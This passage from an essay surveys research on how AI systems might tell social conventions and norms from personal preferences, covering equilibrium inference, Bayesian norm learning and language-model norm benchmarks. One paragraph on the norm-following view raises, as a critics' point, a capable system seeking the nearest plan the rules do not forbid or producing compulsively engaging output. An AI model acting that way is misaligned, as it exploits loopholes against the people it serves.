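The logit equations are still useful. They hold at every logit equilibrium, even when the game has others, and the two-town calculation used them at two different equilibria of one game. But noise alone does not solve the problem, and strong conventions are likely to be the hardest to learn from. Freihaut and Ramponi give an upper bound on how many observations a learner needs, and it grows with the inverse fourth power of the probability of the rarest action. If the share of drivers on the wrong side falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the bound rises ten-thousandfold. A learner may need far fewer observations than the bound, but the more closely people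 follow a convention, the fewer departures there are to learn from.

The missing information has to come from another source. Researchers have tried supplying the payoffs in advance, watching many partners do the same task, and watching the same people when they are with different people.

### Inferring the equilibrium when the payoffs are known

Roboticists began with the easier half of the problem. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) simulates a robot crossing an open space with several people. Everyone wants to reach a goal with little effort, at low speed and without collisions. Two people whose paths cross can do this in two ways, depending on who goes first. For three people, the simulations produced eight equilibria. All three can circle one another clockwise or counterclockwise, or they can pass through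 the middle in any of six orders.

The robot treats the people's equilibrium as a hidden state. It starts with 50 random guesses at everyone's strategies and solves the game from each one to find a nearby equilibrium. Every tenth of a second, it compares people's positions with those predicted by each candidate equilibrium. It gives more weight to the candidates that predicted well and merges duplicates. It then plays its own part in the most likely equilibrium.

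Over 100 simulations, this robot predicted people's paths more accurately than one that picked an equilibrium at random. In another 100, where the robot also moved, outcomes improved for everyone, not just the robot. With three players, updating one candidate took just under 2 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real time, but with five players and 150 candidates, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, which is too slow for a busy corridor.

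Peters and colleagues assume that the robot knows everyone's goals and costs, and that the people have already agreed on an equilibrium among themselves. The people were simulated by programs solving the same game, so they did agree. The assumption of known costs matters more for telling conventions from preferences. Peters and colleagues remark that people may have "cultural or otherwise unmodeled preferences" for passing on one side, and they count it as a merit that the robot will adapt to these anyway. This is a merit for crossing a room. But because the robot treats people's costs as fixed, it cannot represent a preference for one side, so it attributes every such regularity to the equilibrium and makes the opposite mistake of treating a preference as a convention.

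They left inferring people's objectives to future work, and others have since taken it up. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, cite a 2023 method by Negar Mehr and colleagues that both infers costs and predicts play, and describe it as a successful application to human driving habits.

### Watching many partners

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, instead compared how different partners behave. If many partners do the same thing in some situation, the task probably requires it, but if they differ, each is probably following a convention. Every basketball player has to dribble, but a raised hand means "pass the ball" only among teammates who have come to use it that way.

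Their agent keeps the two apart in separate neural networks. It uses one task module with all partners and a separate partner module for each. To choose an action, it multiplies the probabilities from the task module and the current partner's module. Training alone could divide what the agent learns between the modules in many ways, so Shih and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the task module toward the average of the agent's best responses to all its partners. This average concentrates on a single action when only that action works, but spreads across several when any of them would work, so that the choice among them depends on the partner module. For a new partner, the agent keeps the task module and trains a new partner module. For a new task with old partners, it keeps the partner modules and trains a new task module.

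This makes sense only if people carry their conventions from one task to the next, so Shih and colleagues tested that on 23 pairs. The partners sat in separate rooms and could not talk. In each of three problems they scored only if both picked the same good option, and two of the problems had two equally good options. After five tries the pairs moved on to three new problems. When the two good options were the same as before, the pairs already had a convention to use, and they matched much more often on their first try than when the options were different.

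Shih and colleagues then tested their agent on a version of this matching game, a block-placing task, and a scaled-down form of the card game Hanabi. The agent with the penalty generally adapted to new partners better than the alternatives did. Most of those partners were programs, though in one experiment they imitated the choices of the human pairs.

The clue fails if the partners are too alike. If an agent learned to drive only with Americans, who all drive on the right, its task module would treat driving on the right as part of what driving requires. Shih and colleagues assume that new partners come from the same distribution as the old ones, which excludes the case where this agent later has to drive with Britons.

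Their agent also has an easier job than a value learner. It knows which partner and which task it is dealing with. It receives the score as it plays, and both partners share that score, so it never has to work out what anyone wants. If a partner preferred one of two equally good options, the agent would treat that preference as a convention too.

### Watching people in different company

Villin and Dimitrakakis also vary the partners, but they do so to find out what people want. Recall Sen's dinner guest, who leaves the last apple in the basket. She may dislike apples, or she may want someone else to have it. In their model, a player's effective reward *Rᵢ* combines her own reward *rᵢ* with the rewards of the other *n* − 1 members of her group:

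$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

Here λᵢ is her altruism. At 0 she ignores the others, at 1 she cares about their average reward as much as her own, and below 0 she gains from their losses.

An observer cannot separate the guest's tastes from her altruism by watching one dinner. But if the guest likes apples and dines with someone who hates them, she will take the last one. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that comparing a person's behavior with different companions is enough in general to separate the two. If an observer sees every player in two groups that behave differently enough, the observations determine each player's altruism exactly and her own rewards up to a constant. For two-player games, observing three people in all three pairings can be enough.

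In the theorem, "differently enough" means that a player's actions must have different consequences in her two groups because the others respond differently. If both groups behave alike, observing the second adds nothing. Observing three American drivers in every possible pairing would therefore reveal no more about the lane than observing one pair did.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states and a pool of four simulated players. Their preferred method first infers how each player behaves, then favors rewards under which that behavior is close to a logit response to the others. It does not assume that the group has reached an equilibrium. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, its error for altruism was 0.024 with data from all four possible groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from a single group. The error for the players'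 own rewards was about seven times larger with one group than with four. A second method, which does assume a logit equilibrium, benefited much less from the extra groups, with an altruism error of 0.059 for one group and 0.040 for four. However, its assumption was true in this test because Villin and Dimitrakakis generated the data from logit equilibria.

A second experiment tested how misreading rewards affects an AI partner's ability to help. Three simulated chefs, slightly ill-disposed toward one another, work in a kitchen two per shift. One cares about cooking, one about delivering dishes and one about both. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' rewards, then replaced one chef with an AI partner whose altruism they could set. At every setting, the remaining chef did almost exactly as well with a partner that used rewards learned from all three pairs as with one that knew the true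 rewards. When the partner used rewards that a rival method had learned from one pair, making it more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes hurt, because it was acting on a wrong estimate of what the chef wanted.

The theorem requires that the players know one another's rewards and that each is equally altruistic toward everyone. Each player's own reward must also depend only on her own action and the situation, which seems to rule out caring whether her action matches another player's. Villin and Dimitrakakis answer that the description of the situation can include anything two players cause together. In driving, "collided" would be a situation that drivers dislike, and keeping right would be an action that they may or may not like. That would separate *m* from *b*, provided the observer saw drivers both in traffic that keeps right and in traffic that keeps left.

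Altruism is also only one reason for considering other people. Some guests leave the last apple because their hosts expect it, and would leave it even if nobody else at the table ate apples, but the model has no term for this motive.

### Who writes down the game?

All of these methods start from a game in which researchers specified the players, what each could do and what the payoffs could depend on. Peters and colleagues supplied the costs, Shih and colleagues supplied the score, and Villin and Dimitrakakis supplied the formula for how one person's rewards count towards another's.

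A critic can say that designers mostly separate conventions from preferences themselves when they model the game, before the learner sees any data. To model keeping right as a convention, they have to realize that people could keep left and that what matters is keeping to the same side as everyone else. Designers who do not see that a practice is a convention will leave out the alternative, and their learner will record the practice as a preference, as the one-person learner did. Burge's isolated society, whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language, would model its language as a game with one equilibrium. The method would then be least reliable where it is most needed, for conventions that people have failed to notice.

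Having more players adds to the difficulty. Twenty drivers choosing between two lanes have more than a million joint choices, and Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the data needed grows exponentially with the number of players. The driving equation avoids this only by assuming that each driver cares solely about the share of others on each side.

Defenders of the view can reply that every learner assumes some game. The one-person learner assumes a game in which *m* is zero, which is a stronger assumption than leaving *m* open. A designer only has to allow that people might care about matching, without knowing whether a practice is a convention, and can then use data from several places to estimate how much they care. The designer doesn't have to list the equilibria either. Peters and colleagues wrote down the costs, and their program found the eight ways of crossing by itself.

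The reply is convincing where designers can see what people gain by matching each other's behavior, as on a road or in a kitchen. Even there, Peters and colleagues' robot can find only the equilibria that its random guesses lead to, and the researchers had to choose the range of guesses to suit the problem. Greetings and forms of address involve no collision that a designer could write into the payoffs. Much of the benefit of greeting people as they greet you is avoiding their disapproval, and a designer who wanted to include that benefit would first have to know what they disapprove of.

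## The view that norms should be inferred as a separate, shared cause

When designers don't know what people disapprove of, the second view proposes that the learner find out by watching them. People's desires differ, but a norm applies to everyone in a place, so if nearly everyone there does something that their own interests don't explain, they are probably following a norm. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, recommend that AI systems find norms by looking for "collective behavior unexplained by individual desires".

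Sen's dinner guest shows why it helps that norms are shared. With a list of forbidden choices like Bossert and Suzumura's, a learner could explain anything one guest did. A learner that watches many guests has to fit a single list to all of them, though each guest can have her own ranking of the options. If lovers of apples and lovers of pears all leave the last piece of fruit in the basket, one entry on the list explains their behavior, and the learner doesn't have to suppose that they all dislike fruit.

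### Three returned trays

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, imagine a visitor in a foreign cafeteria who sees a diner carry a tray across the room to a rack. The diner may like returning trays, or people there may be supposed to return them.

Some invented numbers show how the visitor could decide. Before seeing anyone, she thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a norm of returning trays exists. She also thinks each diner has a 0.2 probability of personally wanting to return a tray, independent of the norm and of what the other diners want. Diners return their trays with probability 0.9 if the norm exists or they want to, and with probability 0.1 otherwise.

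Without a norm, then, a diner returns a tray with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of the norm after one returned tray:

$$P(\text{norm} \mid \text{returned}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.26} \approx 0.60$$

By the same rule, the probability that this diner wanted to return the tray rises from 0.20 to 0.40. Both explanations become more probable because one person's behavior can't distinguish between them. The second and third columns of the table show what happens as more diners return their trays.

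| Diners seen, all returning trays | Norm, if desires are independent | First diner's desire, if desires are independent | Norm, if everyone or no one has the desire | The desire, if everyone or no one has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

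Without a norm, the visitor would have to believe that three strangers happened to share an uncommon wish to return their trays. A norm explains all three returns at once, so its probability rises to 0.95. The probability that the first diner had that wish falls back to 0.23, because the norm already accounts for what she did. Statisticians call this explaining away, and the one-person learner in the driving example had no way to do it.

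### When people want the same thing

The calculation works because the visitor assumed that diners' desires are independent. In the last two columns, the visitor instead assumes that either everyone wants to return trays or no one does. After the first few diners, the probability of a norm stays at about 0.68, however many more people comply. The norm and the common desire predict the same behavior from every diner, so observing more diners only rules out the possibility that neither exists. The probability therefore depends only on how likely the visitor initially thought each explanation was, which gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.68.

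People often want the same things because they have similar bodies and live in similar circumstances. Everyone in the cafeteria might return trays because the rack stands next to the exit. A visitor who hadn't noticed this, and who assumed that each person's desires were independent of everyone else's, would become almost certain of a norm that doesn't exist.

In the town where families bury their dead because their faith requires it, the same assumption leads the learner to wrongly dismiss a preference. Knowing that most families want burial would help. If the learner gave each family a 0.9 probability of wanting burial, and otherwise used the numbers from the cafeteria, three burials would raise the probability of a norm only from 0.30 to 0.36. But thirty in a row would raise it to 0.87, because the learner would still expect some families to want something else.

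Roboticists face a version of this problem when they want a machine to learn what it must never do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers methods that infer one shared constraint from experts who pursue different rewards, and *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) develops a method that learns from several tasks. These methods need experts with varied goals. If people carrying cups to the kitchen, the study and the bedroom all avoid the same rug, the rug is probably off limits, but if they are all going to the kitchen, it may just not be on their route. One method in the survey, by Lindner and colleagues, treats any behavior outside the range of the demonstrations as unsafe. That is sensible near dangerous machinery, but a learner that had seen only American roads would classify driving on the left as unsafe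 even in Britain.

Another remedy is to observe the same people in other places, where they have the same desires but different local norms apply. If a diner stops returning trays when she eats across town, her habit probably came from a norm. Villin and Dimitrakakis used a similar comparison to separate tastes from altruism. They found that without it, people's own rewards stay ambiguous even if the learner already knows how altruistic everyone is.

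### Do people reason this way?

Tan and Ong tested whether people infer norms this way. They recruited 200 Americans online and gave each two stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, whom Bailey hasn't noticed, either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Avery drops a crumpled piece of paper in the street, and Darcy either objects or says nothing.

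For each story, some participants estimated how likely the norm and the desires were beforehand, and how each would affect what people did. Tan and Ong put these estimates into several models of how norms work. Other participants judged how likely the norm and the desires were after learning what Bailey and Casey, or Avery and Darcy, had done. The last two columns of the table give the correlations between each model's results and these judgments.

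| Model | Can the norm change desires? | Can the norm affect actions directly? | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Yes | Yes | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | No | Yes | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | Yes | No | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | No norm in the model | No norm in the model | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | No desires in the model | Yes | 0.384 | 0.461 |

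The tray calculation corresponds to the joint effect model. As that model predicts, participants thought the norm was less likely after Bailey left the tray, and more likely again if Casey objected.

Participants' estimates supported the fully connected model, in which a norm makes people want to comply and also affects what they do whether or not they want to. That model predicted participants' conclusions best in the littering story, but in the tray story it did worse than the joint effect and desire mediation models and no better than the model with no norm. Tan and Ong suggest that participants may have had different theories of norms in mind, which would make the models harder to compare. They also note that a prohibition tends to conflict with what people want, which may make the norm's separate effect easier to see. They favor the fully connected model, but its average correlation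 over the two stories, 0.939, is barely above the joint effect model's 0.931.

The study is weak evidence for the central idea of this view, that learners should pool what they see across many people. Each story had only one person who could comply and one who could object, and before anything happened, many participants were already sure that the norm existed. Tan and Ong also set aside what they call descriptive norms, which are mere statistical regularities, because they think people can learn these by direct observation. They leave open how someone gets from seeing that everyone does a thing to concluding that everyone is supposed to, which is the hard part of learning a practice like keeping right.

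If participants are right that norms change desires, the tray calculation needs correcting. Suppose half of the people who live under the norm come to want to return their trays. After three returned trays, the probability that the norm exists is still 0.95, but the probability that the first diner wants to return the tray is now 0.51 instead of 0.23. Explaining away mostly disappears, because evidence of a norm is now also evidence that people want to do what it requires. The fourth view starts from the possibility that norms change desires.

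### Norm-augmented Markov games

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, turned the idea into a working learner. A Markov game is a game in steps, in which everyone's actions together determine the next situation and each player's reward. Oldenburg and Tan add norms, each of which is a rule that sorts behavior into compliance and violation. Player *i* then acts to maximize

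$$R'_i = R_i - \sum_{\nu} P_i(\nu)\, C_i(\nu)\, \nu(h)$$

Here *Rᵢ* is what she wants for herself. For each possible norm ν, *Pᵢ*(ν) is how likely she thinks it is to be in force, and *Cᵢ*(ν) is how much she loses by violating it. The term ν(*h*) is 1 if her behavior so far, *h*, violates the norm and 0 otherwise. Everyone has her own *Rᵢ*, but all of them are supposed to follow the same norms.

Edelman and colleagues recommend this framework, although they also criticize theories that explain norm-following by an intrinsic reward. The framework's intrinsic penalty for violations is much the same thing. But the framework keeps that penalty in a separate term, so a learner can still infer what people want apart from it.

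The test world has apple orchards, a river that slowly fills with dirt, and patches of land that belong to particular agents. Apples grow more slowly when the river is dirty. Three experienced agents follow five norms. For example, nobody may take apples from another agent's land, and agents in the cleaner role must clean the river when more than 30 percent of it is dirty. A newcomer watches them for 300 steps and considers 68 candidate norms, which Oldenburg and Tan generated by combining simple conditions. Some are sensible and others are absurd, like a ban on moving while facing east. The newcomer starts by giving each candidate a probability of 0.05.

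After every step, the newcomer updates each candidate by Bayes' rule:

$$P_{t+1}(\nu) \propto P_t(\nu) \times \pi(a \mid h, s, \nu), \qquad \pi(a \mid h, s, \nu) \propto \exp\big(Q^{\nu}(s,a)\big)$$

The second formula is logit choice again, with the noise σ set to 1. *Q*^ν is the value of an action to an agent who complies with ν, and the newcomer computes it by planning as that agent would.

For example, suppose an agent passes an apple on a neighbor's land. The apple is worth 1 to the agent, and the penalty for breaking a norm is also 1. (Both are Oldenburg and Tan's values, but this example ignores everything that happens later.) If no norm forbids taking the apple, the agent takes it 73 percent of the time. If one does, the penalty cancels the gain, and the agent takes it half the time. Each apple left on the ground therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.50/0.27, or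 about 1.86. Ten in a row raise the norm's probability from 0.05 to 0.96, just above the 0.95 at which the newcomer starts to obey.

The newcomer learned most of the five norms within the 300 steps without seeing any sanctions, while earlier systems that learned by trial and error had needed millions of steps. The exception was a norm that farmers must pay cleaners in apples, which reached an average probability of only 0.4. Farmers had to chase their cleaners around the map to pay them and often failed, and the newcomer took these failures as evidence that no such norm existed.

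In another experiment, agents died and novices replaced them. The ban on picking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. The obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because novices could learn a role's duties only from the other agent in that role. This kind of learner can therefore miss norms that are hard to follow or that apply to few people.

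### Why the learner invented norms

The newcomer more often made the opposite error, accepting norms that did not exist. With five norms in force, it had found 83 percent of them by the end (a recall of 0.83), but only 32 percent of the norms it had accepted were real (a precision of 0.32). That is about four real norms and nine false ones. Watching for longer raised recall but lowered precision, which had been 0.47 a quarter of the way through. When only one norm was in force, precision ended at 0.06.

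Oldenburg and Tan give two reasons why the learner accepts extra norms. The first is that many candidates overlap. If cleaners must act when the river is 30 percent dirty, they will also be seen cleaning it at 40 percent, so the learner accepts both rules. The second is that, to save computing time, the learner updates each candidate as if no other norm existed, so evidence that one rule explains the behavior doesn't count against another. The extra norms do little harm, since anyone who follows the real rule follows them too, and to that extent the precision figure understates the learner's performance.

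The other reason is what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The newcomer often concluded that agents must not move when more than 55 percent of the river is dirty. Nobody had broken this supposed rule, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty.

Such errors can build up through the updating rule. Suppose that stepping onto some patch of ground would lower an agent's reward by 3, for reasons that have nothing to do with norms. The newcomer expects the agent to blunder onto it about 5 percent of the time if no norm forbids it, and about 2 percent if one does. Each time an agent stays off the patch, the odds of a norm rise by 3 percent. After 194 such occasions in a row, the probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.95, and three agents over 300 steps can provide up to 900. The experiment probably made this worse, because the newcomer assumed that agents sometimes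 blunder, but the experienced agents always took the action they calculated to be best. The blunders that would have counted against a false norm therefore never happened.

Oldenburg and Tan also left three novices together with no norms to learn. Each novice tried out candidate norms for 15 steps at a time, choosing the more probable ones more often, and the others counted its compliance as evidence that the norms existed. The three came to agree on a set of norms, many of them useless. They adopted the ban on moving when the river is more than 55 percent dirty in about 60 percent of the 13 runs, and the ban on moving while facing east in nearly half. One sensible rule, which required some agents to clean the river, was as common as any of these. Useless rules may still benefit a group, as the section on the fourth view discusses, but no agent had wanted to stand still when facing east.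 An AI system that tried out norms while people watched could likewise help create the norm it then reported.

### Pure conventions involve no sacrifice

Norms are easiest to infer with this method when following them means giving something up. The diner crosses the room, and the agent leaves the neighbor's apple on the ground. An American driver gives up nothing by keeping right once other drivers do, so that norm is harder to infer.

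The drivers from the earlier sections like neither side better (*b* = 0) and value matching at *m* = 4.69. When 99 percent of the others keep right, each driver keeps right 99 percent of the time. A norm with a violation penalty of 1 would raise that to 99.6 percent. Under the updating rule, seeing a driver keep right therefore multiplies the odds of a norm by only 1.006, while seeing one keep left multiplies them by 0.37. If 99 of every 100 drivers in the footage keep right, each hundred lowers the odds by about 30 percent.

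The learner would conclude that drivers keep right without a norm that requires it, which is correct for a pure convention. But it could reach that conclusion only because the designer had told it that drivers value matching each other. Supplying that information is the first view's remedy, so looking for a shared cause added nothing.

Now suppose the designer leaves collisions out, as the designer of the one-person learner did. Nothing in the drivers' own rewards then favors either side, so when 99 percent of them keep right, the learner infers a norm. This is a better mistake than inferring a taste, because norms apply to particular places, and an assistant that accompanied an American to London would look for the local rule and keep left. It is still a mistake, because a norm in this framework keeps people from doing something they would otherwise do. A planner might therefore conclude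 that drivers would welcome the end of the rule, or at least wouldn't mind it.

The same learner would also infer a norm in the burial town if nobody had told it that families want burial. It would give the same answer for keeping right, burying the dead and returning trays, because it would attribute to a norm whatever its designer had not explained. How well the method works therefore depends on how much the learner already knows about what individuals want, which the method was supposed to help find out.

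It is also somewhat unclear what the method is meant to detect. Oldenburg and Tan's formal definition requires only that agents expect everyone to comply nearly all the time. Bicchieri would call these empirical expectations, and they are enough for a convention, so keeping right satisfies the definition even though the updating rule wouldn't detect it. Edelman and colleagues are stricter, saying that a system for learning norms should exclude common practices that are not normative, such as trends. If everyone in a town starts wearing wide trousers, their earlier tastes may not explain it, but nobody is obliged to wear them. To exclude the trousers, a learner needs evidence about whether people think others ought to comply.

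### What sanctions add

Sanctions are the most direct evidence of a norm, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines norms by them. Under this definition, choosing one option over another is normative when people conventionally encourage that choice or discourage the alternative. The paper adds that a behavior can be a convention without being a norm, and vice versa.

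Sanctions can help to separate norms from shared tastes, because people don't tell each other off for not liking strawberries. Suppose that the visitor has seen so many returned trays that the probability of a norm has levelled off at 0.68, with a common desire as the main rival explanation. Then one diner walks out without returning a tray, and someone tells him off. If bystanders do that 20 percent of the time when there is a norm and 2 percent of the time when there isn't, the rebuke multiplies the odds of a norm by ten and raises its probability to 0.96. If everyone had kept quiet, the probability would have fallen only to 0.64.

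A rebuke can have other causes too. Casey may just want a tidy table, so Tan and Ong's models give the onlooker desires as well. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, point out that drivers honk to warn each other of danger as well as to complain. They avoid this ambiguity in their simulations by having every agent know which events are sanctions. Each agent then learns to predict what the group punishes and is motivated to punish the same things. An agent that could punish another but doesn't counts as approving.

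Real people let many violations pass. For *Norm enforcement in the city*, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) had assistants break each of two norms 150 times in the main subway station in Athens. Some stood on the left side of an escalator, which is meant to be left clear for people walking. Others dropped a piece of paper or a plastic bottle in front of a passenger.

| | Standing on the wrong side | Littering |
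|---|---|---|
| **Violations that drew a rebuke** | 19.3% | 4% |
| **Passengers surveyed who said it would bother them** | 45.5% | 90.7% |

Passengers enforced the escalator norm nearly five times as often as the norm against littering, although only half as many said they would mind the violation. The most common reason people gave for keeping quiet was fear of retaliation. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis suggest that someone who litters seems more likely to retaliate, because everybody knows the norm and only an antisocial person would openly ignore it. Some rebukes had nothing to do with norms. Of the 23 people who explained why they had asked the assistant to move over, five said only that they were in a hurry.

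A learner that treated silence as approval would count 144 approvals of littering and 6 objections. It would do better to compare how often people object to littering with how often they object when nobody has broken a norm. If a passenger who hadn't littered would get such a rebuke one time in a thousand, each rebuke multiplies the odds that a norm exists by 40, while each silence lowers them by only 4 percent, so the six rebukes far outweigh the 144 silences. A learner can therefore infer a norm from sanctions even if they are rare. But the frequency of sanctions is a poor guide to how much people care about a norm, and ranking these two norms by how often people enforce them would get the order wrong.

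Sanctions may also fail to show which rule was broken. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often sanction by silence or exclusion and leave the offender to guess the reason. In its experiments, a language model joined a group of other models that shared their reasoning only with members who followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message. A newcomer who broke the rule got the reply "No response." Methods that took these refusals into account copied fewer of the members' personal quirks along with the rule, but still copied some. The paper suggests that a learner should ask whether a message would have been refused without a given feature. To find out, the learner would have to change one feature at a time, which is easy in a simulated debate but could offend people at a real event such as a funeral.

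### Language models as newcomers

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models combine all this evidence. A model runs its own errand in a simulated café or shop alongside at least five other agents. One of 50 arbitrary norms is in force, such as which door to leave by, and anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the model has to rely on its final written description of the norm in new situations.

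The best model, Claude Opus 5, finished its errand without a violation in 55.3 percent of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0 percent, but its rate rose to 90.7 percent when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm. The best human performances, on half of the norms, averaged 88 percent.

The models' descriptions of the norm improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept stating that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups, although it had seen 173 such approaches go unpunished. It revised this only after it received a red X itself. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer learned entirely from what others did, but these models made little use of that evidence. Fine-tuning a small model on related tasks raised its success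 rate from 0 to 13.7 percent on norms it hadn't seen, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

Two features of the test limit what it can show about conventions. In every run, at least one agent breaks the norm so that the newcomer sees a punishment. Where people follow a practice closely, there are few violations to punish, and Balafoutas and Nikiforakis had to commit their own. Li and colleagues also designed the final tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm, which means a newcomer who ignores the norm always fails. By contrast, a newcomer to American roads who ignored every norm would still keep right just to avoid a crash.

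Drivers would keep right even if nobody honked, so a lack of sanctions doesn't show that they prefer the right side for its own sake. Sanctions also don't show that people comply only because of a norm. The burial town might well reproach a family that chose cremation, but nearly every family would still want a burial if the reproaches stopped.

On the Athens escalators, nearly everyone stands on the right, and a passenger who insists that someone move there wants one more person to conform. That meets Lewis's fourth condition for a convention. His fifth is that the passenger would want people to stand on the left if everyone else did. A passenger who only wants one side kept clear meets this condition, unlike one who thinks the right is the proper side. Both would say the same thing to the person blocking the way in Athens, so their insistence still doesn't show whether the fifth condition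 is met.

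## The view that AI should learn norms instead of preferences

A robot escorting a tourist through the Athens subway should stand on the right of the escalator, whatever reason the passengers behind it have for wanting it there. Supporters of the third view think that most of what an AI system does among people is like this. The system needs to know what people in a given place accept and object to, but it can usually act well without knowing the reasons for their rules. On this view, the robot learns correctly if it learns "stand on the right here" as a local rule.

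On this view, an AI system should infer norms and follow them. The previous view also has machines infer norms, but mainly to separate them from what individuals want. A system that follows norms can still mistake a common habit for a rule, or a local rule for a universal one, but it has no reason to treat Americans' driving on the right as a preference.

### Learning what not to do

The simplest argument for the view starts from the premise that an AI system doesn't have to know everything people want, as long as it avoids mistakes so bad that people can no longer build a better one. Ordinary research already teaches systems what to do, because a system that can't do its job is useless. Researchers know much less about teaching systems what *not* to do, but people already share a lot of knowledge about what not to do. For instance, someone hiring a cleaner doesn't need to mention that vases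 shouldn't be smashed, because any cleaner knows that. A machine could learn some of this by observing its surroundings. For example, a spotless carpet in a busy house suggests that people don't walk on it in muddy shoes.

Norm following also differs from value learning in how the system uses what it learns. A value learner estimates a reward function and looks for the action that scores highest. A norm rules out some actions and leaves the rest open. "Keep right" doesn't determine where a car goes, so a person still has to choose the destination. Norms also belong to groups. A value learner that serves many people has to combine their conflicting wishes, whereas people who have settled on a norm have already resolved some of those conflicts. Even a perfectly accurate list of what individual drivers want might show only that none of them prefers either side of the road, and a robot would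 still need to know which side they drive on to avoid a crash.

Supporters add that norms should be easier to learn than values. Few people could list their own values, or even say what a value is. But children learn the norms of their society, so norms can evidently be learned, and researchers can check a machine's answers against norms they know.

So far, language models don't learn norms as selectively as children do. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage. Wynn and colleagues, whose newcomers had copied other members' quirks along with the group's rule, then tested whether models would do the same. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told it about the limit, and gave some members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying them would leave fewer words for the task. The models kept copying, and nearly all of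 them got worse at both doing the task and following the real norm. Both scores fell by more than half for the model that had done best before.

Critics also argue that norms work because the people who follow them have ordinary human abilities. Suppose a society encourages everyone to say whatever others will find interesting. Among people, the worst result is some tiresome conversation. A machine with superhuman skill might follow the same norm and produce something its listeners couldn't stop listening to. More generally, a system pursuing a goal will tend to look for the nearest plan that the rules don't forbid.

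Following a rule to the letter can be dangerous too. A robot that never enters a home uninvited would wait outside while someone lay unconscious in a fire. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, since a robot standing idle in a doorway could keep people from leaving the room. Supporters concede that a fixed list of prohibitions would probably fail, but they think norm following might still work if the norms could change as fast as the technology does.

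### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for norms on the limits of preferences. It argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters to people but a poor target for AI. Preferences vary with context and change over the years, and many depend on other people. One person may follow a norm of equality because it is convenient, while another, such as a feminist, follows it because she believes in it. When someone's preferences conflict, or an oppressive norm has shaped them, an assistant needs another standard for deciding which to serve.

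Their alternative is to hold each AI system to standards that suit its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would, which in their account includes admitting uncertainty about what its user wants, leaving hard choices to the user, and refusing to harm others. The assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, because it can't help without knowing them, but its role's standards determine what it does with that information.

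Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers who train chatbots on people's ratings are already teaching them norms, though the developers usually describe the result as matching human preferences. The raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, regardless of what they would personally enjoy. A rater who marks down a chatbot for calling a stranger "mate" may be happy to hear the word from friends. In that case, a system that stored the rating as a personal dislike would mistake a convention for a preference.

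A common proposal for systems that affect many people is to add up everyone's preferences and maximize the total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that different people's preferences may not be comparable, that the calculation would be intractable, and that no developer has an incentive to build such an impartial machine. A high total also doesn't make something acceptable. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, but a fair standard might still give copyright holders a veto.

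Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that the people affected by each kind of AI system negotiate standards for it. People can often agree on a rule without agreeing on how good every outcome would be. For example, a driver who prefers the left and one who prefers the right can both accept a rule to keep right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect norms to save effort, because a system has to learn only a limited set of constraints. This is open to doubt, because Wynn and colleagues, who also want AI systems to learn norms, describe norms as vast in number, often arbitrary and quick to change.

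The view also requires researchers to distinguish norms from values, which they often fail to do. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) describes values as abstract goals that people hold across situations, and norms as expectations tied to a role or setting. It reviews 281 papers on making language systems behave in socially desirable ways. Seventy-five of them treated this as optimizing for preferences, and these typically captured the values and norms behind people's ratings only indirectly. Annotators also labeled the behavior that each of the 281 papers aimed for, and their most common label was "underspecified".

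### Reading a community

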